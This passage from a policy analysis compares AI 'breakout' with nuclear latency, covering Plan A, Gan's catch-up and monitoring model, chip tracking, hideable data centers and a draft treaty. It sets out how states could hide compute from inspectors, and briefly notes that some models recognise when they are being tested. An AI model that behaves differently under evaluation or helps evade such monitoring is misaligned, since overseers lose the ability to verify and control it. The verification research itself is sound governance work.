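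The number of actors could rise much faster if developers published a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with enough chips to run the model could then use it and remove its safeguards without training their own. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect this to happen if governments regulate lightly, and think it would drastically increase the danger from malicious users. Nuclear latency has never spread this way, because anyone with a published centrifuge design would still have to build the centrifuges.

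### Plan A and its hidden project

The most detailed proposal for a world of latent AI powers is Plan A, a scenario by Thomas Larsen and five co-authors. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which announced it in 2026, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 that prevents superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from arriving in 2030. They limit improvements in AI software from about 2030, while the number of chips keeps growing. The two governments together raise a shared limit on AI capability, pause in 2035 at about the level of the best human experts, and start raising it again in 2040.

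Both governments know where nearly all the chips are and can audit them. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5% that a cheating government might hide. According to a passage quoted in *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip.)

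The covert Chinese project in the scenario itself is smaller, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of those are used for AI research and development. The project therefore has 1/400 of the world's computing power and 1/200 of what had been going into research. On the scenario's assumptions, even a project with the full 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, and so gain a decisive advantage.

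One reader asked why a covert project would need ten years to finish what open developers had been about to do in one, especially when Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms. The reply from Plan A's side was that computing power drives most of the progress, and a covert project would have very little of it even if it copied the published algorithms. For the same reason, Plan A lets capability grow mainly through additional chips.

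*Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team behind the estimate had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. It also says that these projects would be much more worrying if the agreement started late. Plan A begins a year before AI can take over the engineering work of AI research. If the agreement began after that point, a covert project could start with AI systems that did much of its research.

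### How better algorithms weaken a limit on chips

Better training methods let a developer get the same result from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor r each year, a project with a fraction s of the original computing power can match a fixed result after

Years = ln(1/s) / ln(r)

With 1/200 of the computing power and a threefold improvement each year, this is 5.30/1.10, or about 4.8 years. With a sixfold improvement it is about 3.0 years. The table also includes a slower rate of improvement and covers roughly the range of hidden computing power estimated for Plan A.

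| Share of the original computing power | 1.5x a year | 3x a year | 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 17.0 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 1/200 | 13.1 years | 4.8 years | 3.0 years |
| 1/70 | 10.5 years | 3.9 years | 2.4 years |

The threefold rate is close to a historical estimate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a factor of 2.8 a year. By this simple formula, breakout time exceeds a decade only if efficiency improves by no more than about 1.5 times a year. The agreement would therefore have to greatly slow research into better algorithms, as Plan A intends. If research continued at its historical pace, the covert project could match the original result before the pause of 2035 began.

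The formula leaves out several factors that would slow a breakout. Developers need chips to find and test new methods, so a small project could not produce these improvements alone and would depend on what others published. Some improvements also help only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured progress came from such improvements, and that small models had improved far more slowly than researchers had assumed. The project would also need chips to run its model after training, and with 1/200 of the chips, it could run far fewer copies than its rivals.

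Other factors left out here would make a breakout faster. A project that trained for a year instead of three months would need only a quarter as many chips. At a threefold rate of improvement, it could start after 3.6 years instead of 4.8 and finish about six months earlier. At a sixfold rate, this saves almost no time, because waiting for better methods reduces the chips needed about as much as training for longer. A hidden project might also add chips over the years, or use AI to speed up its own research.

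A single algorithmic breakthrough could matter more than steady progress. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic expected that researchers would eventually publish an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict what researchers may tell each other. Another reader thought this unlikely, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. A third pointed out that secrecy would not make the agreement safe, since the American and Chinese governments would both know the algorithm and could each run it in secret. Astral Codex Ten accepts that such agreements become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, which is one reason it gives for finishing the work within a few decades.

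### Gan's model of a mutual pause

A government might instead resume its whole national program in secret. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates how long such a government would take to catch up with a paused leader, and whether two rivals would keep paying for enough monitoring to deter the attempt.

Gan measures capability on a scale that runs from 0, where AI can automate the engineering of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances by its own research and by diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done:

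Follower's progress per month = own research + δ × gap

The gap is the difference in capability, and δ is the fraction of it that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops and the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed a, the catch-up time from a gap of G is

Catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Suppose a leader pauses with a 100-point lead, diffusion closes 10% of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research closes another 2.5 points a month. The follower starts by gaining 12.5 points a month, and at that pace it would catch up in eight months. It takes about 16 months instead, because the follower has less left to learn from the leader as the gap shrinks. A paused leader therefore has more time than the follower's initial pace suggests.

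In the full model, the follower's own research speeds up as its computing power and AI systems improve. Gan takes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project as targets, and chooses the other numbers to fit them. Diffusion then accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress, but nobody has measured this share. With the seven-month lag that Finke reports, the simpler formula above would give about 70%.

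If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A follower that broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to catch up. If it waited a year, it would need 8.61 months, and if it waited two years, 5.74 months. Catch-up time falls by less than half each year because extra chips speed up the follower's own research but not diffusion.

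The response window is the catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own program. Gan counts this window from the start of the breakout, so the leader has to both discover the breakout and respond to it within that time.

### What the rivals would pay for monitoring

Gan gives each country a payoff, in arbitrary units, of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out undetected gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. If the leader catches the follower in time, it restarts and both end up with the payoff of 1.0. Breaking out is then unattractive if

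2.5 ≥ p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

where p is the chance of discovery within the response window. This requires p to be at least 32%. If inspectors would make m discoveries a month on average against a cheating country, the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − exp(−m × w). To reach 32%, m has to be at least 0.383/w. Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring needed.

Monitoring also reduces each country's payoff, and Gan sets the reduction at 27 units for each unit of m. Neither country will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 units it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The minimum m needed to deter a breakout equals this maximum when the response window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than accept the monitoring required.

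| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Most the countries will pay for (m) | Agreement supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.0556 | No |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9, and support for the agreement ends then. Before then, the agreement is possible but not guaranteed, because a race is also an equilibrium. Each country will race if it expects the other to.

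The monitoring in this example is also fairly weak. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Governments worried about a reckless or mistaken rival would want a much better chance of discovering cheating.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan says the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan assumes the four payoffs, the cost of monitoring, the growth of computing power and its effect on research speed, and a fixed 12-month window for discovering a breakout by the leader. The initial lag and catch-up time are judgements taken from the AI Futures Project. Changing just one input can move the end date a long way.

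| Change | Last month in which the agreement is supported |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supported |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader's window also shrinks as computing power grows | 12.4 |
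| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never supported |

The follower in the main example is surprisingly weak, since its own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow and it depends on diffusion for the rest of its progress. In Plan A, China has about a tenth as much computing power as the United States before the deal. If China used it as productively as the leader uses its own, Gan's results imply that support would end between month 2.5 and month 8. A rival that depends less on copying is harder to hold back by pausing, because its own research does not slow as the gap closes.

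On the other hand, Gan's rate of growth in computing power is probably too high for the later years of Plan A. In that scenario, growth slows after 2034 to roughly a doubling every 18 months. A rough calculation with Gan's equations at that rate puts the end of support at four to five years, close to the length of Plan A's planned pause. (The comparison is loose, because Gan's countries pause at the start of the capability scale and Plan A's pause near the end of it.)

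Support for the agreement also depends on how dangerous AI is assumed to be. Gan's payoffs allow for a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the model's simulation of development gives about 80%. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to respond to a breakout is not believable. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and the agreement is supported only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development is assumed to carry a 25% chance of catastrophe, a race is tolerable enough that support ends almost at once. An agreement may therefore require rivals to fear AI enough to want a pause, but not so much that neither would respond to a breakout.

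Gan also treats overtaking the paused leader as a victory. In the model's main example, however, a follower that overtook an unsuspecting leader would still lose the longer race. The leader would restart on schedule after three years and reach the top of the scale first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. Breaking out helps the follower only if it can use its temporary lead for something decisive, such as disabling the leader's program. The model does not cover whether a lead of a few months would allow that, which depends on military power and cyberattack.

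The direction of Gan's result is better supported than the date. If computing power keeps growing during a pause and extra computing power speeds up research, the same gap in capability gives the leader less and less time. Rivals who compared only their best models would miss this, because the models would not have changed.

### A breakout with the chips already in place

Plan A's covert project is slow because it has few chips, but the chips in declared data centers could also be turned against the agreement. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, calculates what would happen if the agreement collapsed after years of growth in computing power. It uses figures from Plan A's material, in which computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

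The explosion would therefore be 25 times faster (5 × 5) by 2033 and about 600 times faster by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without the agreement would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

These figures depend on how much research speeds up with extra computing power. On Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, a tenfold increase makes research only about three times faster. The explosion would then take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Either way, other governments would have little time to respond. Both estimates also depend on more chips removing whatever else limits the research, such as experiments that take a fixed time to run.

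A growing stock of banned algorithms would add to the danger. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the banned ones at once. Forethought also expects more companies and countries to acquire enough chips and software during the 2030s, so the number of possible defectors would grow while the breakout time shrank.

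How much this matters depends on what would happen without the agreement. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion anyway, and thinks it would almost certainly end in disaster, has little reason to worry that a later one would be faster. Someone who thinks a chip shortage would otherwise prevent an explosion should worry much more, because Plan A would remove the shortage.

Davidson leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. There would then be no large stock of chips to misuse. Governments could also add chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy data centers they had already built. Better software can leak to covert projects, though, and Davidson thinks adding chips is probably a safer way to make AI more capable, since developers can use large models whose reasoning people can read.

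Limiting software slows a covert project that has few chips, but it leaves declared data centers ready for a very fast breakout. Limiting chips makes declared data centers less dangerous, but it gives a covert project better methods to copy. Plan A limits software and relies on each side's ability to destroy the other's data centers to prevent an open breakout. It also describes a version that limits chips as worth working out in detail.

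### Newcomers, and why the estimates differ

A country outside the agreement could also catch up. Finke considers an agreement among NATO members and China that limits the computation used to train any one model. In this scenario, an outsider buys enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center for them. The fastest construction of a leading data center so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a site that uses a gigawatt of power would take 12 months. Finke therefore recommends that members be able to withdraw on four months' notice, so they could resume development before the outsider caught up.

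The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal to warn other countries, while Finke's notice period is short so that members can free themselves from their own limits in time. As under the NPT, a hostile member could use the clause to prepare a breakout legally.

Four months is a reasonable choice for an outsider that already has the chips, but it covers only construction, and training the model would take longer. An outsider without the chips would need far more time, because new large data centers and chip factories take several years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Finke also notes that a limit on computation would not stop progress, because better training data and algorithms would keep improving the models that the agreement allows.

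The estimates therefore describe different events.

| Who breaks out | Starting position | What it has to reach | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A follower that secretly resumes its national program | Six months behind a paused leader | The leader's level | 12 months at the start of the pause, 5.74 after two years |
| A covert project under Plan A | No more than about 1.5% of the world's chips | An intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage | More than a decade |
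| A party to Plan A that misuses its declared data centers | Nearly all its chips, in place | Superintelligence | About two weeks in 2033, less than a day in 2040 |
| A country outside an agreement | Enough chips, but no data center | A data center for a training run at the limit | 4 to 12 months |
| A developer that is withholding a dangerous model | The trained model | Release | Almost none |

Most of the difference comes from how many chips the actor can use and how much of the work it has already done. The same is true of nuclear breakout times, but nuclear analysts can check their formula against real plants, while nobody has tested the AI estimates against an actual breakout. The end points of the AI estimates are also much less certain than a quantity of uranium, because nobody has built a superintelligence or knows what it would require.

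In 2025, Barnett and Scher listed as open research questions how long an actor would need to make its own chips, build a data center or reach a given level of AI capability from different starting points. They were considering a world in which countries restrain one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. They think such a world could be stable only if each country could see much of what its rivals were doing. Such visibility is probably possible while training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this may not last.

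## Whether an AI breakout could be seen and answered

Rivals can restrain one another only if each would notice a breakout and still have time to respond. Nuclear inspectors weigh uranium and count centrifuges. Most proposals for monitoring AI similarly start by counting chips, because chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make.

### Counting the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks. Inspectors would have to stop declared data centers from breaking the rules, make sure new chips went only to declared data centers, and find undeclared chips.

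New chips are the easiest to track. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory those processors need. Governments could monitor these companies' factories, or close them if an agreement were failing. A secret factory for such chips is not feasible today because it would have to be very large and complex.

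Governments would also have to find the chips already sold. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That figure is a loose upper limit on the size of any secret cluster, and it doesn't show that one exists.

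Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI's survey of large data centers located only about 15% of the chips, though it did not look for smaller sites. Plan A estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten, which would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million missing instead of a million. Plan A assumes that governments could use the chip companies' customer records, whereas Epoch AI worked from public sources. Governments with those records would surely do better than outside researchers, but nobody has tried using them to find chips that an owner is determined to hide.

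A hidden stock of chips could be spread across several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend focusing more on tracking chips than on searching for buildings, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many data centers. Several sites with about 5,000 chips each might together do a training run that none could do alone.

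### Facilities small enough to hide

Smaller data centers are harder to find. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates with a calculation of how long each facility would need for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in a draft treaty described below. The calculation assumes each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible signs | Chance of finding it if nobody hides it | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
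|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Very large cooling plant | High | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers too big for the building | Fairly high | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Low | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low | 10 months |

In one test, an automated search of satellite images recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed four smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 MW. Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centers draw power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and telephone exchanges. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, which inspectors could conceivably visit. It has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 MW.

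These estimates assume that the owner does nothing to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if the owner deliberately hid it, inspectors could not rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The number of chips a project needs will also fall. If training methods keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need 10,000 after about two years, 1,000 after four and 100 after six.

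A government might try to hide chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in 75 to 100 sealed pods on the seabed. Existing cables can carry the 150 to 200 MW it would need, and seawater would cool it. Maintenance is the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, the underwater cluster would have one about every half hour, and many would need somebody to clean or reconnect a cable.

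Once the pods were running, they would be hard to detect. In most coastal waters, currents would disperse the heat before it visibly warmed the surface, and a listening device would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km to pick up the sound. Construction would be much easier to spot. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables, and satellites can follow them. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would find it easier to hide chips underground or in an ordinary industrial building. Their findings make the oceans a smaller worry, but detection depends heavily on starting surveillance before construction, since a cable laid before an agreement would attract little attention.

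### Research, algorithms and copied models

A secret enrichment plant needs many centrifuges, but a useful AI experiment may need only a few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project trying to reach the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to find.

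Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on research, a few of which prevent violations more than detect them.

| Target | Number of methods | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants | A small project leaves few traces |
| Declared organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, advance review of research plans | No help against an unknown project |
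| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, allowing only approved models | No help with hidden chips |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Securing model weights and algorithms | Cannot show who already has them |

Whistleblowers and intelligence services are probably the best means of finding a secret project. Defectors helped expose nuclear programs in Taiwan and Iraq. American financial regulators give informants 10–30% of the penalties they help to collect, and have paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A scientist who exposed a secret state project would risk far more than a bank employee, so Scher suggests offering asylum to the scientist's family as well.

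Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough for interviews and monitoring to be practical. If governments made the research a crime, Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10% and progress in algorithms slowed in proportion, the number of chips needed for a given result would fall tenfold in about 21 years instead of two. This would make an agreement far more durable. But the guess is speculative, and AI systems could soon replace the human researchers, leaving no employees who could be interviewed or defect.

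In one of the more promising checks, inspectors would review training on declared chips for methods that nobody had published before the agreement. A covert project might still invent such a method, but it would need large clusters, and it could not use the method in the world's largest data centers without risking discovery. Inspectors could also test models for abilities that known methods did not explain. Those tests would not cover a model that its developer kept secret, and some models now recognise when they are being tested.

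Algorithmic secrets are harder still to control, because some are short enough to memorise. Stolen model weights are hard to detect because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. Governments could require chips to run only approved models, but Scher points out that the nearest precedent, the software locks on films and music, has a poor record. Hidden chips would also escape the rule. Preventing the theft is probably the most useful protection, though Scher doubts that companies' security would withstand a well-resourced state.

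### The tools and agreements that exist

Most of the technology for monitoring declared data centers is not ready. Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research. In the second half of 2026, IFP, an American think tank, still described the field as being at a very early stage, with barely 50 people working on it worldwide even by an optimistic count.

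The methods in development would let a country show what its chips were doing without revealing its secrets. A device could measure a data center's power use and infer what kind of work it was doing, or inspectors could repeat a small sample of the work to check the owner's account. An AI inspector might read confidential code, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a slow link to the outside could still answer customers' questions but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run.

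Until such tools work, inspectors could fill much of the gap by entering data centers, counting chips and installing cameras. This would be intrusive, and IFP warns that an agreement made too soon might require shutting down data centers because nobody could check them more selectively. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, expects the mature technology to be cheap. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. If he is roughly right, political consent and development time are greater obstacles than money.

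Governments had agreed to little of this when IFP published its report. The United States and China had a dialogue about AI, and IFP urged the American government to use it to prepare verification measures. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips, and laws in California and New York had prompted companies to publish plans for managing the risks of their models. None of these arrangements gives one country's inspectors the right to enter another's data centers. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support work on the tools needed for an international slowdown.

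### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They argue that a state which tried to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with espionage and cyberattacks that spoiled training runs, and could go as far as bombing data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They advise governments to make the steps of escalation clear and to build data centers away from cities.

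The analogy with nuclear deterrence is incomplete because a nuclear power can wait until an enemy attacks and then retaliate, while sabotage has to come before the AI project succeeds. The saboteur must therefore know that the project exists, where it is and how close it is to success. As Teague and colleagues note, this deterrence depends on locating a rival's computing power. It would work best against a huge data center that took years to build, and poorly against 10,000 chips in a disguised warehouse.

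A rival would also have to decide what would justify an attack. A data center can switch within hours from serving customers to training a dangerous model. If a breakout could succeed within weeks, a government that waited for proof might act too late, so it would be tempted to attack on suspicion, as in preventive wars over nuclear programs. A government that feared such an attack would have good reason to bury its chips or spread them out, which would make its intentions harder to judge.

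Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could reply that most sabotage would be much less drastic than an air raid. A cyberattack need only delay a project, and saboteurs could repeat it and often deny responsibility. This makes the threat more believable than a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed country. But sabotage may achieve only a delay. The strikes on Iran destroyed centrifuges but left Iran with its knowledge and probably its enriched uranium. An attack on a data center would likewise leave intact the algorithms and any copies of the model stored elsewhere.

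### The 2025 draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a full draft treaty meant to stop progress towards superintelligence well before anyone is close to a dangerous system. The United States and China would lead it and bring in as many other countries as possible. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that advanced AI towards superintelligence or made violations harder to detect.

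The limits are low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues insist on wide membership because they think a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by only the United States and China might last a couple of years.

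The 16-chip rule fits the training limit well, since 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations by the calculation used in the table above. But the rule would be very hard to enforce, because 100 chips could do the same work in ten months and would fit in an ordinary-looking container. The rule also leaves room for research, because anyone could lawfully own 16 chips without monitoring, and eight were enough for about half of the methods in Scher's example.

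The ban on research, which Scher and colleagues say they would otherwise dislike, is mainly meant to stop better methods from reducing the number of chips needed for dangerous AI. Without the ban, inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips, until even ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

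Another objection is that the treaty lets countries keep their chips, so a government that openly broke it might succeed before others could intervene. Scher and colleagues concede that scrapping the chips and the factories might lengthen a breakout to a decade or more. But they prefer to keep existing AI services available and rely on inspection, sanctions and, if those fail, unspecified other means of disrupting a rogue project. This is a large concession, comparable to leaving a country's centrifuges installed and depending on other governments' willingness to act quickly.

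Critics also fear that a system for tracking researchers and chips would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence in private hands might give one to ten people unrivalled power, which would be worse. Their answer is strong for someone who expects superintelligence soon but much weaker for someone who doubts it, because the treaty would require surveillance to prevent a danger that might never arise. They also accept that governments lack the will to adopt the treaty now, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

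### Plan A's enforcement

Plan A would let AI keep improving under supervision. Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year. Each government would regulate its own companies, and foreign auditors would check what those companies were doing.

Publishing training methods, as Plan A requires, would help outsiders judge whether a model was safe, but it would also help secret projects. One of the plan's authors estimates that, with full publication, a covert project could use about 38% of the declared companies' progress. If auditors worked in isolation and released almost nothing, the share would fall to about 7%, but the public would learn almost nothing relevant to safety. Plan A accepts the higher share because it expects secret projects to have too few chips to exploit the published methods quickly.

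The plan deals with open breakout by making new data centers easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its in Canada. Neither country could defend data centers so close to its rival, but each could blow up its own before the rival captured them. Both would then fall back on smaller stores of chips, agreed in advance and roughly proportional to what each had before the deal. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo said the aim is to return to the position before the deal, so that chips added since then would not speed up a renewed race.

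The arrangement resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946, under which seizing a nuclear plant would have brought no lasting advantage. But Canada and Mongolia would have to agree to host targets, and two governments would have to keep demolition equipment ready in some of the world's most valuable buildings. Destroying the chips would not fully restore the earlier position, because everyone would still have the better algorithms they had learned in the meantime.

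Plan A expresses more concern about open collapse than about secret cheating. One author estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously deteriorate within ten years. Another estimates a chance of about 20% that a covert project would overtake AI development under the deal, or come close enough to force the other side to act. Assuming a constant annual risk, these are about 6.7% and 2.2% a year. The second author thinks a covert success would be slightly worse than a collapse, but not by enough to make it the greater concern.

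These figures are personal judgements, but the history of nuclear agreements gives them some support. The 2015 Iran deal began to fall apart when the United States openly withdrew while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied, so better detection would not have saved it. If the same is true of AI agreements, governments should put as much effort into limiting the damage if one collapses as into finding hidden chips.

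*Plan a by ai 2040* also hopes that cheating will become harder. In its scenario, the deal grows more stable once lie detection works on humans, because anyone who refused a test would look guilty. Existing polygraphs give little support for this hope, since scientists have not established that they work reliably for screening. The paper puts the chance of something like its plan happening at 5–20%, and even then Kokotajlo sees a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

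### Two actors or thirty

Most of these proposals begin with the United States and China. The risk may look very different if many more governments or companies could break out. Suppose each has the same chance p of doing so in a year, independently of the others. With n actors, the chance that at least one breaks out is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses p = 1%, which is an illustration and not an estimate.

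| Actors | Chance of at least one breakout in a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 18% |
| 5 | 5% | 39% |
| 10 | 10% | 63% |
| 30 | 26% | 95% |

For thirty actors to be as safe as two, each would need a yearly chance of about 0.07%, or one in 1,500. An arrangement that works well enough between two cautious governments could therefore fail among thirty equally cautious ones.

The actors are unlikely to be independent, though. If each has a 1% chance a year overall, the combined chance for thirty could be as low as 1% if they always broke out together, or as high as 30% if no two broke out in the same year. A shared cause would lower the combined chance. Suppose that in nine years out of ten no actor would break out, but in the tenth a newly published algorithm gives every actor a 10% chance of doing so. Each actor's average is still 1% a year, but the chance of at least one breakout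 falls from 26% to just under 10%. In the tenth year, however, an average of three actors would break out, and other governments might be unable to respond to them all.

The number of actors can also change how each one behaves. If fear that one of 29 rivals was about to cheat doubled each actor's own chance of cheating to 2%, the chance that at least one of the 30 would cheat would rise to 45%. If the other 29 instead watched each actor closely and acted together, and this cut each actor's chance to 0.25%, the overall chance would be about 7%. Both patterns have occurred with nuclear weapons. India's test increased Pakistan's desire for a bomb, while Argentina and Brazil made it easier for each other to hold back.

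No one can determine the number of AI actors in advance. It will grow as dangerous models require less computation, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as this happens. Published models could also increase the number of actors suddenly, and IFP estimates that models with published weights are only about eight months behind the leading ones.

### How nuclear and AI latency differ

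Nuclear inspectors can look for both machines and material. In AI, chips correspond to centrifuges, but no scarce material corresponds to uranium or plutonium. Inspectors who lose count of a country's centrifuges can still search for its enriched uranium, but inspectors who lose count of its chips have much less to fall back on. Chips are easier to monitor in one respect, because their production depends on fewer suppliers than centrifuge production does. Kemp argued that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge, but nobody says that about advanced chips.

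The difference is larger because model weights can be copied. A thief who steals them has the model and so does the company, whereas a country that gives away enough plutonium for a bomb has that much less for itself, and the recipient still has to build the weapon. Agreements can keep nuclear latency within a small group of states by controlling material and plants. For AI, they would also have to prevent every leak of the most dangerous models, because nobody can be sure of recovering all the copies.

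Private companies own some nuclear plants, including the one at Rokkasho, but none sells anything close to a bomb. AI companies compete to sell the capability that governments would want to limit, and they may know far more about it than their governments do. A treaty between states would therefore depend on each state's control over its own companies. However, the letter of July 2026 suggests that secrets are harder to keep at a company with thousands of employees than at a weapons laboratory.

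Uncertainty about where danger begins affects every proposal. The IAEA's threshold of 25 kg of uranium-235 is a convention, but it rests on physics that all governments accept. The treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ operations is a cautious guess about models that nobody has built. Governments could disagree in good faith about whether a training run was dangerous, and one acting in bad faith could exploit that disagreement.

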